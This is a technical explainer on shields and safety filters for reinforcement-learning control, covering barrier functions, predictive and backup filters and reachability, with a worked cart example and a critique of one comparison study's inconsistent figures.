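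### Why more variables make shields expensive

The guarantee holds for the real machine only if the model includes every cell the machine could reach from any state in the current cell. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which presents a tool for building shields on such grids, proves that a shield for its finite model is also a shield for the continuous system.

This requirement makes large cells useless. Suppose the speed cells are 0.2 m/s wide and each step lasts 10 milliseconds. Full braking reduces the speed by only 0.02 m/s per step, so a cart near the top of its speed cell stays in that cell. The opponent can exploit this at every step to move the cart towards the wall without letting it slow down. The model then treats every moving cart as unable to avoid the wall, and the shield blocks all movement. Cells no wider than 0.02 m/s would solve this part of the problem, but a range of 0 to 2 m/s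 would need 100 of them. The position cells have to be small for a similar reason.

The total number of cells is the product of the cell counts for each variable. With ten cells per variable, a machine with four variables needs 10,000 cells, and one with 13 variables, like the robot in Derajić's dissertation, needs ten trillion. With 100 cells per variable, even four variables require 100 million.

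Engineers can reduce the computation by leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states, or about nine variables with ten cells each. Uppaal Coshy also lets the user choose a different cell size for each variable, so the grid can be fine only for the variables that need it.

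*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) changes the coordinates instead. For the cart, a good choice would be to replace the position p by z = p + v²/4, the point where the cart would stop if it braked fully. The edge of the safe region, which is a curve cutting through many cells in the original coordinates, then becomes the straight line z = 1, which can coincide with a grid line. Full braking leaves z unchanged, so the opponent can no longer push a braking cart into the next cell. A coarse grid is then enough, although finding such coordinates requires some understanding of the machine.

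Software has been another obstacle. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that connects shield construction with Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and a risk threshold. The library computes the risks once before training and can then act as a pre-shield or a post-shield. If no action meets the threshold, its pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

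In one of their tests, an agent crossed slippery ground next to lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept the number of violations small, while the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another test, the agent had to reach its goal without being caught by an adversary on a fixed patrol route. With a shield that assumed the adversary would make the worst possible moves, the agent learned the task quickly. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably. Both tests used small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. The library generates models of such grid worlds automatically, but for most other machines the user has to write the model. Pranger and Könighofer say that the library can currently handle only small state spaces because it stores every state individually.

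### Learning the risk instead of computing it

Some recent methods estimate the risk of each action from experience, without a complete model, using a second neural network called a safety critic. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, use one-step safety estimates to train a critic that predicts whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and the agent performed its task equally well. *RECREG* (2026) offers several versions for different amounts of prior knowledge, including one that uses no model.

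The guarantees are weaker than those of a computed shield. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget and mixes its policy with the safest known action whenever the critic predicts that the budget will not be enough. This guarantees only a limit on the expected cost, and the limit loosens as the critic's error grows. In the paper's introductory example, the budget is 0.5 and the best policy takes a costly action half the time. A classical shield would always block that action, as a hard state constraint requires.

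A critic also has to learn about danger from data, which gets harder as the policy improves because violations become rare, as described in the previous section. To learn that (4, 2) is lost, the critic would need runs that reach that state or other information about crashes. The backward search identifies the state as lost in its first round, before the cart has moved.

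## How does a safety filter correct a continuous command?

A shield stores its answers in a table, which becomes impractically large for a machine with many state variables. A safety filter avoids the table by computing an answer only for the current state while the machine is running.

### The common problem

Let C be a control-invariant set inside the limits. At every control step, the ideal filter solves this problem:

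minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the permitted commands u that keep the next state in C

If the proposed command keeps the state in C, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Safety over the whole run follows by induction. The state starts in C, each filtered command keeps it there, and the definition of C ensures that a command that does so also exists at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a filter may be able to verify only some of the safe commands. It may therefore reject a safe command, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

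As the cart in the first section showed, the limit itself can't replace C. Even so, some published safety layers try to prevent violations only at the next time step, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) note in *Safety Filtering While Training*.

C has a formula for the cart, so the ideal filter is easy to compute. Suppose the cart is at 0.8 m, moving at 0.8 m/s, with control steps of 0.1 seconds. After one step with acceleration u, its position is 0.88 + 0.005u and its speed is 0.8 + 0.1u. Substituting these into p + v²/4 ≤ 1 gives u ≤ −0.94. The filter therefore changes a proposed +1 m/s² to −0.94 m/s² and leaves a proposed −1.5 m/s² unchanged.

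Most machines have no such formula, and the constructions below differ mainly in what they use instead.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. In discrete time, the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₖ), with 0 < η ≤ 1

This limits how much of the remaining margin the machine can use up in one step. With η = 0.2, a margin of 10 cm can shrink to 8 cm after one step and 6.4 cm after two. The proof of safety takes one line. If h(x₀) ≥ 0, applying the condition k times gives

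h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵏ h(x₀) ≥ 0

The continuous-time version is ḣ ≥ −αh, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive gain. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s, which concerns only the boundary of the safe set. Some later versions required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which would stop the cart from moving any closer to its limit. The modern condition lets the cart approach the limit, but more and more slowly.

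The condition also pulls the state back if it leaves the safe set. Outside the set h is negative, so −αh is positive and h must rise. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies the effect of small errors in the machine's model. In the simplest case, an error that lowers ḣ by at most ε lets h fall no lower than −ε/α. With ε = 0.02 m/s and α = 2 per second, the cart could go up to 1 cm past its limit.

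For many machines, the command enters the dynamics linearly, so ḣ = a(x) + b(x)·u for some known a and b. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ −αh(x)

This is a quadratic program, meaning that the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, and standard software solves small ones quickly. If there is only one constraint and the command has no limits of its own, the solution is a formula:

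u = u_proposed + b × max(0, −αh − a − b·u_proposed) / ‖b‖²

Suppose the cart has a speed limit of 1.5 m/s. Then h = 1.5 − v and ḣ = −u, and with α = 2 the condition becomes u ≤ 2(1.5 − v). At 1.2 m/s, the filter reduces a proposed command of +1 to +0.6.

A gain that is too large for the control rate can cause a violation. With α = 20, the filter allows +2 m/s² at 1.4 m/s, and after a 0.1-second step the cart is moving at 1.6 m/s. The continuous-time condition held when the filter checked it, but not for the rest of the step. The discrete condition rules this out because it requires η, which corresponds to α times the step length, to be at most 1, and here it would be 2.

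### Relative degree

A position limit is harder to handle than a speed limit. For h = 1 − p, the first derivative, ḣ = −v, doesn't contain the command u, so the quadratic program can't change ḣ by adjusting u. The command appears only in the second derivative, ḧ = −u. The number of differentiations needed for the command to appear is the relative degree, which is 1 for the cart's speed limit and 2 for its position limit.

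Ames and colleagues solve this by applying the barrier condition repeatedly. With both gains equal to 2, the cart's two expressions are

ν₁ = ḣ + 2h = −v + 2(1 − p)

ν₂ = ν̇₁ + 2ν₁ = −u − 4v + 4(1 − p)

If ν₁ starts non-negative, requiring ν₂ ≥ 0 keeps it that way. In turn, ν₁ ≥ 0 keeps h non-negative. The filter therefore enforces

u ≤ −4v + 4(1 − p)

At p = 0.8 m and v = 0.3 m/s, the right-hand side is −0.4, so the filter replaces a proposed +1 with −0.4. If the policy keeps proposing +1, the cart's distance from the limit after t seconds is (0.2 + 0.1t)e^(−2t), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

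Ames and colleagues describe the same method on a simulated walking robot that has to place its feet on stepping stones. This requirement applies only when the foot lands at the end of each step. They replace it with two conditions that apply at every moment: the swinging foot must stay inside one circle and outside another, which together guide it to the stone. Both conditions concern the foot's position, so their relative degree is 2.

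### When the formula asks for too much braking

At p = 0.8 m and v = 0.8 m/s, the cart's filter requires u ≤ −2.4, but the brakes can deliver only −2, so a quadratic program that includes this actuator limit has no solution. Full braking would still stop the cart at 0.96 m, before the mark.

The proof does not cover this state because it requires ν₁ ≥ 0 at the start, which at 0.8 m means a speed of at most 0.4 m/s. If the required command is clipped to −2, the cart brakes fully for about 0.08 seconds, after which the formula allows gentler braking. If the policy continues to propose +1, the cart passes the mark about half a second after the start, at roughly 0.16 m/s. The filter causes this violation, which steady full braking would have prevented.

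Raising the first gain to 4 would make the proof cover the starting state, but the filter would then require −3.2 m/s². The problem also occurs at states the proof covers. At p = 0 and v = 1.8 m/s, ν₁ is positive and the cart needs only 0.81 m to stop, but the original formula again requires −3.2 m/s².

Ames and colleagues describe a way to build actuator limits into the barrier. The engineer picks an evading manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin that the machine would have if it started the manoeuvre in state x. For a cart moving towards its limit, this gives

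h = 1 − p − v²/4

This is the stopping-distance condition from the first section. Its derivative is ḣ = −v(1 + u/2), so the relative degree is 1 while the cart is moving. Full braking makes ḣ zero, which always satisfies the barrier condition inside the safe set. With α = 2, at a position of 0.8 m and a speed of 0.8 m/s, the filter requires an acceleration of −1.8 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. At the same position and 0.3 m/s, it reduces a proposed +1 m/s² to +0.37 m/s² instead of −0.4 m/s².

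When the manoeuvre has no simple formula, a computer can simulate it, but the quadratic program also needs the gradient of h. Ames and colleagues warn that this becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows. Another option for polynomial dynamics is to search for a polynomial h using sum-of-squares programming, which engineers have used for lane keeping and cruise control. The resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary. Kushwaha and Biron still list infeasible quadratic programs and deadlock, where the machine is safe but stuck, among the open problems for barrier methods.

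### Planning a way out

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the safe set. It searches for a plan whose first command is close to the proposed one and which ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the search as follows:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖ over plans u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1), subject to

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), starting from the measured state
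- every planned state and command is within its limits
- the last state x_N is in the terminal set

The terminal set contains states from which a known controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. For the cart, it could be all positions up to 1 m at zero speed, and an emergency plan can end in any of these states.

The objective includes only the first command. The others only have to form a safe continuation, so, unlike MPC, the filter doesn't solve the tracking problem. Suppose the policy proposes +1 when the cart is at 0.8 m and moving at 0.3 m/s. One step later, the cart is at 0.835 m and moving at 0.4 m/s. Two steps of full braking then stop it at 0.875 m. These three steps form a valid plan, so the filter accepts the command.

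The length of the plan limits which commands the filter can accept. With N = 3 and the terminal set above, the cart can't go faster than 0.4 m/s anywhere on the track, because only two steps are left for braking after the first command. With N = 11, it can reach 2 m/s. A larger terminal set would also allow higher speeds with a short plan, but someone has to find that set first.

The filter also has to act when it finds no new N-step plan. This can happen even if the previous step had one, because the terminal controller may keep the machine within its limits without keeping it in the terminal set. With an exact model, the unused part of the previous plan is still valid. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter therefore searches for a plan with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. If it finds no full-length plan in the meantime, the machine reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes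 over.

A stored plan can also help if the optimiser crashes or runs out of time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that control physical machines, says more generally that a safety filter needs a fallback for failed optimisations, as well as fresh state estimates.

### Leaving room for disturbances

A real machine drifts away from its plan, so the plan needs a margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for later steps. If a limit has the form "position ≤ L", the i-th planned state has to satisfy "position ≤ (1 − εᵢ)L", where

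εᵢ = ε(1 + √ρ + √ρ² + … + √ρⁱ⁻¹)

Here ε sets the size of the margin, and ρ, a number below 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. The faster the correction, the less the margin has to grow along the plan.

The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. With ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and plans of 20 steps, the upper limit tightens to about 181 degrees for the first planned state and 114 degrees for the last. The pendulum can still reach the top, because each plan only has to swing it back down to a terminal set within 30 degrees of the bottom. The policy learned the swing-up in eight episodes, about 30 seconds of operation, without a violation, whereas the same learning method broke the limits without the filter.

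Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the machine stays safe with a chosen probability if the model error is below some positive bound and the run starts from a state where the filter can find a plan. The theorem doesn't give the size of this bound. They suggest running sampled simulations and lowering the permitted error until none of the simulations breaks a limit, and they also chose the pendulum's margins by sampling. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends partly on the kind of testing described in the third section.

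Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a version that replaces each planned state with a set, called a tube, of every state the disturbances could produce. The whole tube must stay within the limits and end in a set where a known controller can keep the system despite any disturbance. For the cart, a disturbance of up to 0.2 m/s² towards the limit would leave only 1.8 m/s² of reliable braking, which would lower the highest safe speed at 0.8 m from 0.89 to 0.85 m/s. Their filter can also minimise the corrections over several future steps instead of just the next one.

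### Backup checks and permissiveness

A backup check replaces the search for a plan with a single simulation. The engineer chooses a backup controller, such as full braking. At every step, the filter simulates the proposed command for one step and then the backup controller until the machine reaches a known safe set. If the simulated machine stays within its limits, the filter accepts the command. Otherwise the backup controller acts, which is safe because the previous check already simulated it from the current state.

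When the cart is at 0.8 m and moving at 0.3 m/s, this check allows a proposed command of +1 because the cart can still stop at 0.875 m. The barrier filter built from h = 1 − p with both gains equal to 2 changed the same command to −0.4. Both filters keep the cart safe from this state, but the backup check is more permissive. A fully permissive filter intervenes only when the proposed command would make a later violation unavoidable.

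For the cart, checking against full braking is as permissive as possible with these time steps, because no other controller can stop it sooner. A weaker backup controller would make the check stricter. Braking at only 1 m/s², for example, would lower the highest acceptable speed at 0.8 m from 0.89 to 0.63 m/s.

A permissive filter can also make the motion jerky. If the policy keeps proposing +1 from 0.8 m and 0.3 m/s, the backup check issues the commands +1, +1, −2, +1, −2 and −2, so the cart alternates between accelerating and braking hard. After these six steps, it stands still at 0.995 m, having used nearly all of the track. With the barrier filter, the cart brakes gently and is still about 8 cm from the limit after the same number of steps.

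The alternation happens because this filter replaces an unsafe command with full braking, even when less would do. At 0.8 m and 0.8 m/s, braking at 0.94 m/s² is enough for the next step, but the filter brakes at 2 m/s². A backup control barrier function makes the transition more gradual. It uses the smallest margin along the simulated backup path as its h, as Ames and colleagues do with their evading manoeuvre, and corrects the command with a quadratic program. Chen and colleagues show that this program always has a solution inside the resulting safe set, because the backup command itself satisfies the condition. They also prove that the relative degree is always 1 under mild assumptions. In many practical problems, a good backup controller gave a safe set close to the largest one possible.

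The smallest margin along a path can be hard to differentiate, because a small change in the starting state may move the closest approach from one moment to another and make the gradient of h jump. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) replaces the exact minimum over the sample times with a smooth approximation. Under the backup controller, the state then stays in the safe set at every sample time and reaches the backup set by the end of the simulated period. Like any check at sample times, this one needs an extra margin to cover the behaviour in between.

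*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares backup barrier functions with two other designs, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, by the set of states in which each filter stays inactive. This is a useful measure of permissiveness because it doesn't depend on how often a particular policy visits the dangerous states.

### Reachability value functions

Backup checks depend on the engineer's choice of backup controller. Reachability analysis instead computes the best possible one. It gives each state x a value V(x), which is the smallest margin the machine will have from then on if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances w are as bad as possible. In discrete time, V satisfies

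V(x) = min { h(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

The computation starts with V = h and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. Like the shield algorithm, it works backwards from violations, but it records how much margin each state has instead of only whether the state is lost. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set that the controller can keep safe.

For the cart moving towards its limit, V is again 1 − p − v²/4. At 0.8 m and 0.8 m/s, V is 0.04, because the best controller stops the cart 4 cm before the limit. At the same position and 1 m/s, V is −0.05, which is the case of the cart in the first section that could not stop before the limit.

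*Physical AI* describes a filter that lets the policy control the machine while V is positive and switches to a safety controller when V reaches zero. This is the most permissive arrangement, although a filter that acts in discrete steps has to intervene slightly earlier. The switch can be as abrupt as in a backup check. *Safety with Agency* (2025) combines reachability with barrier functions so that a filter assisting human racing drivers changes their actions as little as possible.

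Running the filter takes little computation once V is available, but computing V on a grid is practical only for machines with few state variables.

### Learned value, barrier and Lyapunov functions

A neural network can approximate V for larger machines, as in Derajić's dissertation. If the network's error never exceeds 5 cm, the filter can allow for it by requiring a predicted value of at least 0.05. At 0.8 m, this lowers the highest guaranteed safe speed to 0.77 m/s. But the margin works only if the error bound holds in every state, and testing sampled states can't establish that.

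*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes a learned barrier-like function for a four-legged robot. A network trained on simulated runs predicts whether the robot will avoid a terminal failure for the next H steps. Failures that happen soon count for more in training than distant ones. Failures would otherwise disappear from the data as the policy improves, so Ju and colleagues store them separately and draw a fixed share of each training batch from that store.

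They train several such networks and base the safety estimate on the most pessimistic predictions. The filter applies the discrete barrier condition to this estimate and corrects the command with a one-constraint formula. If the network takes the command as an input, the filter needs no model of the robot. Ju and colleagues found that a longer horizon H catches slowly developing failures better but is harder to train and can make the filter overcautious. The method doesn't bound the network's errors, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within a hard limit.

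Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use a Lyapunov function instead. This is a measure V_L of the distance from the desired state, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Their policy adds small torques to those of a conventional robot-arm controller, and the filter adjusts the total so that

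V̇_L ≤ −αV_L

The arm therefore never leaves the region V_L ≤ V_L(x₀), where x₀ is its starting state. If this region lies within the limits, the arm can't break them. The condition is stricter than a barrier condition, because V_L has to shrink even far from any limit. Ames and colleagues point out that this also makes every smaller region around the target invariant, which safety doesn't require.

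V̇_L has the form a + b·u, so the correction is again a simple formula. It fails where b is zero, because the command then has no effect on V̇_L and the condition holds only if V_L is already shrinking fast enough. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that such states generally form a surface, so a designer can't dismiss them as isolated points. Close to that surface, the formula divides by a very small number, and the corrected command can require more torque than the motors can deliver.

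This method also needs a large margin for model errors. Cirrincione and Fagiolini give a conservative bound of about 600 on the slope of their learned function within a typical region, so an error of 0.01 in the modelled dynamics could change V̇_L by as much as 6.

### What slack gives up

Designers often add slack so that the filter's calculation always has a solution. For the cart's original barrier filter, the problem becomes

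minimise (u − u_proposed)² + w·s² subject to u ≤ −4v + 4(1 − p) + s, s ≥ 0 and −2 ≤ u ≤ 2

where s is the slack and w is its price. At 0.8 m and 0.8 m/s, there is now a solution, u = −2 with s = 0.4. But if w is only 1 and the policy proposes +1, the cheapest solution is u = −0.7, so the cart brakes at about a third of its capacity.

The filter may also use slack when none is needed. At 0.3 m/s, the command −0.4 satisfies the original condition. With w = 10 and a proposed +1, however, the filter outputs −0.27, because a small amount of slack is penalized less than the extra change to the command. A penalty of w·s instead of w·s² avoids this if w is large enough. In this example, any w above 2.8 makes the filter output exactly −0.4. The threshold depends on the state and the proposed command, so one fixed w may not be large enough everywhere.

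Slack turns the hard constraint into a penalty, as in reward-based safety, except that the filter makes the trade-off separately at each step. Ames and colleagues avoid this in a controller that combines tracking and safety in one quadratic program. They allow slack in the tracking condition but not in the safety condition, so the controller sacrifices tracking when the two conflict. Slack in tracking doesn't help when the safety condition conflicts with the actuator limits.

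Slack is more useful for recovering after something has gone wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that small deviations from the model can leave a predictive filter without a solution. They add a second optimisation problem with slack, which always has a solution and steers the state back towards the region where the original filter works. The state approaches that region only asymptotically, so the machine may be outside its limits for a while.

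### Changing the reference instead

If the controller's tracking error has a known bound, the designer can change the reference instead of the controller's commands. Suppose the cart never strays more than 5 cm from its reference. A planner that keeps the reference at or below 0.95 m then keeps the cart at or below 1 m. This 5 cm margin requires proof that the error can never be larger, whereas the margins in the second section were based on a typical disturbance.

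In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) use a function V_e(e) to bound the tracking error e. They require V_e to decrease whenever V_e(e) ≥ 1, for every permitted disturbance and planner command, so an error that starts in the region V_e ≤ 1 never leaves it. They enclose this region in an ellipsoid and shrink the planner's permitted set by the size of the ellipsoid.

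They jointly train a neural-network controller, the ellipsoid and a second network for V_e. The controller also learns from examples produced by MPC. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical statements about numbers, then searches for a combination of error, disturbance and planner command that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and continue training. If it finds none, the bound holds within the range searched, up to the solver's numerical precision.

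The certificate covers only one controller, so retraining the controller means repeating the check, whereas a safety filter works with any policy. The margin is also the same everywhere, so the cart has to stay 5 cm from the limit even when its tracking error is only 1 mm.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, also use no filter. Their policy for a hovering quadrotor chooses among conventional feedback controllers instead of commanding the motors directly. Engineers have certified these controllers in advance, so Tsai and colleagues conclude that every sequence of choices is safe. However, their proof gives each controller its own safe region and shows that the drone stays in that region if the controller never changes. If the policy switches, the drone could leave one controller's region while using another controller. To cover switching,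 the proof would need a single region that works for all the controllers.

### Requirements, guarantees and running costs

| Construction | What it needs | What it guarantees | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A valid h, a model, and gains that suit the actuators and control rate | No violation from a start in the safe set, as long as the quadratic program has a solution and the model is accurate | Low: a small quadratic program or a formula |
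| Predictive filter | A model, a terminal set and a bound on disturbances | No violation if the first step has a valid plan and disturbances stay within the bound | High: an optimisation over the whole plan at each step |
| Backup check | A model, a backup controller and a safe set where the backup path ends | No violation if the backup controller is safe from the starting state and the model is accurate | Moderate: one simulation per step, plus gradients for a backup barrier function |
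| Exact reachability | A model, a bound on disturbances and a large computation beforehand | No violation from any state that a controller can keep safe, apart from grid and time-step errors | Low: a table lookup |
| Learned value, barrier or Lyapunov function | Training data, and usually a model | No hard guarantee without a proven bound on the network's error | Low: one or more network evaluations and a formula |
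| Changed reference | A certified tracking-error bound for the specific controller | No violation if the initial error, disturbances and planner commands stay within the certified range | Moderate: planning within tighter limits |

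## Do external safety layers beat reward-based safety in direct comparisons?

Safety filters usually require a model or other engineering knowledge that penalties don't require. If a filter leads to fewer violations than a penalty, the reason may be the filter itself or this extra information. The experiments in this section compare safety layers with other ways of training, but none fully separates these two explanations.

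### What a fair test holds equal

A fair comparison gives both methods the same task, limits, starting states and learning algorithm. If the filtered policy learns inside a model and the penalised policy learns by trial and error, a difference in return may come from the learning algorithms rather than the safety methods.

The training budget should include the data used to fit the filter's model. If an engineer collects 10,000 steps of random driving for this purpose, the penalised policy should get 10,000 extra training steps. Any violations during the random driving should be included in the filter's total.

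The safety filter and the reward penalty also need equal tuning, as Kunapuli and colleagues found when they compared learned and conventional controllers. The right penalty weight depends on how much reward a violation earns, so a single weight for several tasks will probably be too small for some of them. An experimenter who redesigns the filter for each task should also retune the penalty for each task.

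Knowledge of the dynamics is the hardest thing to equalise between the two methods. A filter that checks p + v²/4 ≤ 1 for the cart uses the fact that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². A penalty can use the same fact if it applies as soon as p + v²/4 exceeds 1, as Massiani and colleagues advise. Comparing the filter with this penalty would show whether the knowledge helps more in a filter or in a penalty. If the penalty instead starts at 1 m, the comparison partly tests whether knowing about the brakes helps, which is not in dispute.

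Ideally, the experimenter trains four versions of the controller: one with neither a penalty nor a safety layer, one with only the penalty, one with only the safety layer, and one with both. Designers of safety layers often add a training term that discourages the controller from proposing unsafe actions, and without all four versions it is hard to tell whether the layer or the term prevented the violations.

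### Six tasks with one learning algorithm

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, by Kushwaha and Biron, who also reviewed Lyapunov and barrier methods, comes closest to this design. It compares four versions of SAC: plain, with a penalty of weight 1, with a Lagrange multiplier, and with a barrier filter whose model is learned from data.

The filter's model is linear, although the machines are not. To make this work, Kushwaha and Biron add 32 nonlinear functions of the state to the original state variables and call the longer list z. They then fit

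zₖ₊₁ ≈ Azₖ + Buₖ

to 10,000 transitions from random commands. This is a finite version of the Koopman operator, which describes nonlinear dynamics as linear dynamics in a larger space. With a barrier h that is linear in z, the filter requires

h(Azₖ + Buₖ) ≥ (1 − η)h(zₖ) + ρ

The extra margin ρ covers the model's error. It is the 95th percentile of the error in h on 2,000 held-out transitions, so about one transition in twenty has a larger error even under the random commands. The filter uses η = 0.9 and allows slack.

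In the version with the filter, training also penalises the policy for proposing commands that fail this condition. The experiment therefore compares a penalty alone against a filter combined with a different penalty, and does not test the filter alone.

Four tasks come from safe-control-gym: holding a cart with a pole still, making the cart track a reference, and the same two tasks for a quadrotor. The cart has to stay within ±0.2 m, and the quadrotor above a minimum height. The other two tasks use walking and running robots from Safety-Gymnasium, called Walker and HalfCheetah, which have a speed limit. Kushwaha and Biron trained each version three times and tested each finished policy for ten episodes. These are the shares of time steps with a violation:

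| Task | Plain SAC | Penalty | Lagrangian | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, holding still | 23.0% | 21.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Cart, tracking | 35.0% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, holding still | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 12.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 82.8% |
| Walker | 77.8% | 13.1% | 3.3% | 37.0% |

The filter has the lowest rate on four of the six tasks. In cart tracking, it also has the highest return, at 97.0, compared with 95.6 for plain SAC, 89.3 for the penalty and 20.8 for the Lagrangian version. In quadrotor tracking, its return is lower and much more variable than the penalty's (170.6 ± 32.1 compared with 192.7 ± 1.1). Kushwaha and Biron attribute the variation to aggressive manoeuvres during which the filter had to use slack.

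### The cart's zero does not add up

The two zeros on the cart are the strongest evidence for the filter in this study, but they conflict with other figures in it.

One conflict is that Kushwaha and Biron report barrier values too large for the stated limits of ±0.2 m. The two barriers, 0.2 − p and p + 0.2, always add up to 0.4, so the smaller one can never exceed 0.2. The smallest values reported are about 1.94 for holding still and 1.81 for tracking. These values would fit a limit of roughly 2 m, ten times the stated one.

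The costs also look wrong. When holding the cart still, plain SAC and the filtered version both have an average cost of 9.6, even though plain SAC supposedly violates the limit at 23% of steps and the filtered version never does. In tracking, the filtered version has a cost of 23.9, close to plain SAC's 28.4 and almost ten times the penalty's 2.5.

It is also hard to see how the filter could have prevented the violations. A position limit has relative degree 2, so the command barely affects the position one step later. Kushwaha and Biron recognise this problem for the quadrotor's height and fix it by adding vertical speed to the barrier, but their barrier for the cart still uses only position.

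For example, suppose the cart from the first section is at 0.7 m, moving at 1 m/s, with its limit at 1 m and control steps of 0.1 seconds. If it brakes now, it will stop at 0.95 m. With η = 0.9, the position barrier requires a margin of only 3 cm after the next step. Coasting leaves a margin of 20 cm, so the filter allows coasting. The cart is then at 0.8 m, still moving at 1 m/s, and can no longer stop before the limit.

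In cart tracking, the filter changed only about one command in 5,000 by the end of training. Kushwaha and Biron take this as a sign that the policy had learned the limit. If so, the training term probably contributed more to the result than the filter did. But that term uses the same barrier as the filter, so it should also have little influence on the cart. The returns and costs look more like those of plain SAC with violations counted against a wider limit. Kushwaha and Biron do not explain the mismatch, and without an explanation, the comparison cannot rest on the reported zero violations.

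### The same problem on other tasks

The study doesn't define its cost, but the figures for the other versions suggest what it is. On Walker and HalfCheetah, their cost is always 1,000 times their violation rate, as it would be if each violating step of a 1,000-step episode cost 1. In quadrotor tracking, the factor is about 250 for all three versions without the filter. The filtered version doesn't follow this pattern:

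| Task | Filter's reported violation rate | Filter's cost | Rate implied by the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.4% | 32.3 | about 13% |
| Walker | 37.0% | 66 | about 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 82.8% | 191 | about 19% |

Shorter episodes could not explain the difference on Walker, because they would mean that the robot earned almost four times as much reward per step as plain SAC. The filtered version's violations may have been counted differently. Kushwaha and Biron define a violation as a negative barrier value, which can miss a quadrotor that is below its minimum height but climbing fast, because its barrier value can be positive.

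The ranking depends on the measure. Measured by cost, the filter was no safer than plain SAC in quadrotor tracking (32.3 against 31.4), and the penalty was far safer than both (1.7). The filter's cost has a standard deviation of 31.8 across three training runs, so one bad run may account for much of that cost. On Walker, the filter had a lower cost than the penalty but still a higher cost than the Lagrangian version.

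There is a further reason to doubt that the filter did much on the quadrotor. Write its constraint as a·u + s ≥ b, where s is the slack and w its price in the objective

½‖u − u_proposed‖² + w·s²

If the proposed command falls short of the constraint, and the motors have no trouble delivering the correction, the filter makes up this fraction of the shortfall by changing the command:

2w‖a‖² / (1 + 2w‖a‖²)

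Kushwaha and Biron set the slack penalty w to 10,000 and report a size of 0.0022 for a after they added vertical speed to the barrier. With these values, the filter makes up about 9% of the shortfall and slack covers the other 91%. Making up 99% would take a penalty of about 10 million. The cart's filter in the previous section had the same weakness, braking too gently because its slack penalty was low.

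### Why the filter failed on Walker and HalfCheetah

The margin for model error, ρ, is about 0.001 on the cart and the quadrotor, 0.698 on Walker, and 1.782 on HalfCheetah. Kushwaha and Biron found that, even with more nonlinear functions, their linear model could not capture the abrupt change in the robot's speed when a foot hits the ground.

The barrier for these robots is the speed limit minus the current speed. For Walker, the filter's condition is

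next h ≥ 0.1h + 0.698

A robot exactly at its speed limit would therefore have to slow down by about 0.7 in one step. To run at a constant speed without slack, it would have to stay 0.78 below the limit, and HalfCheetah would have to stay 1.98 below. If the motors can't meet the condition, the filter uses slack and its guarantee no longer holds.

Kushwaha and Biron's figures don't support their further claim that the filter switches off when the robot is far above its limit. They argue that the right-hand side becomes negative there, so any command satisfies the condition. But at Walker's lowest reported barrier value, −7.81, the right-hand side is only about −0.08, so the filter still requires the robot to lose almost all of its excess speed in one step. No realistic command can do that, so the filter needs slack here too.

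Changing η did not help. With η = 0.7, the filter overrode the policy at 85% of steps, and the robot never learned to walk properly. Its violation rate was low, at 6.7%, but its return was only about 26, compared with 2,607 for η = 0.9. With η = 0.5, the return rose to 3,405, but the robot was above its limit at 84.5% of steps. The 0.7 and 0.5 settings each had only one training run.

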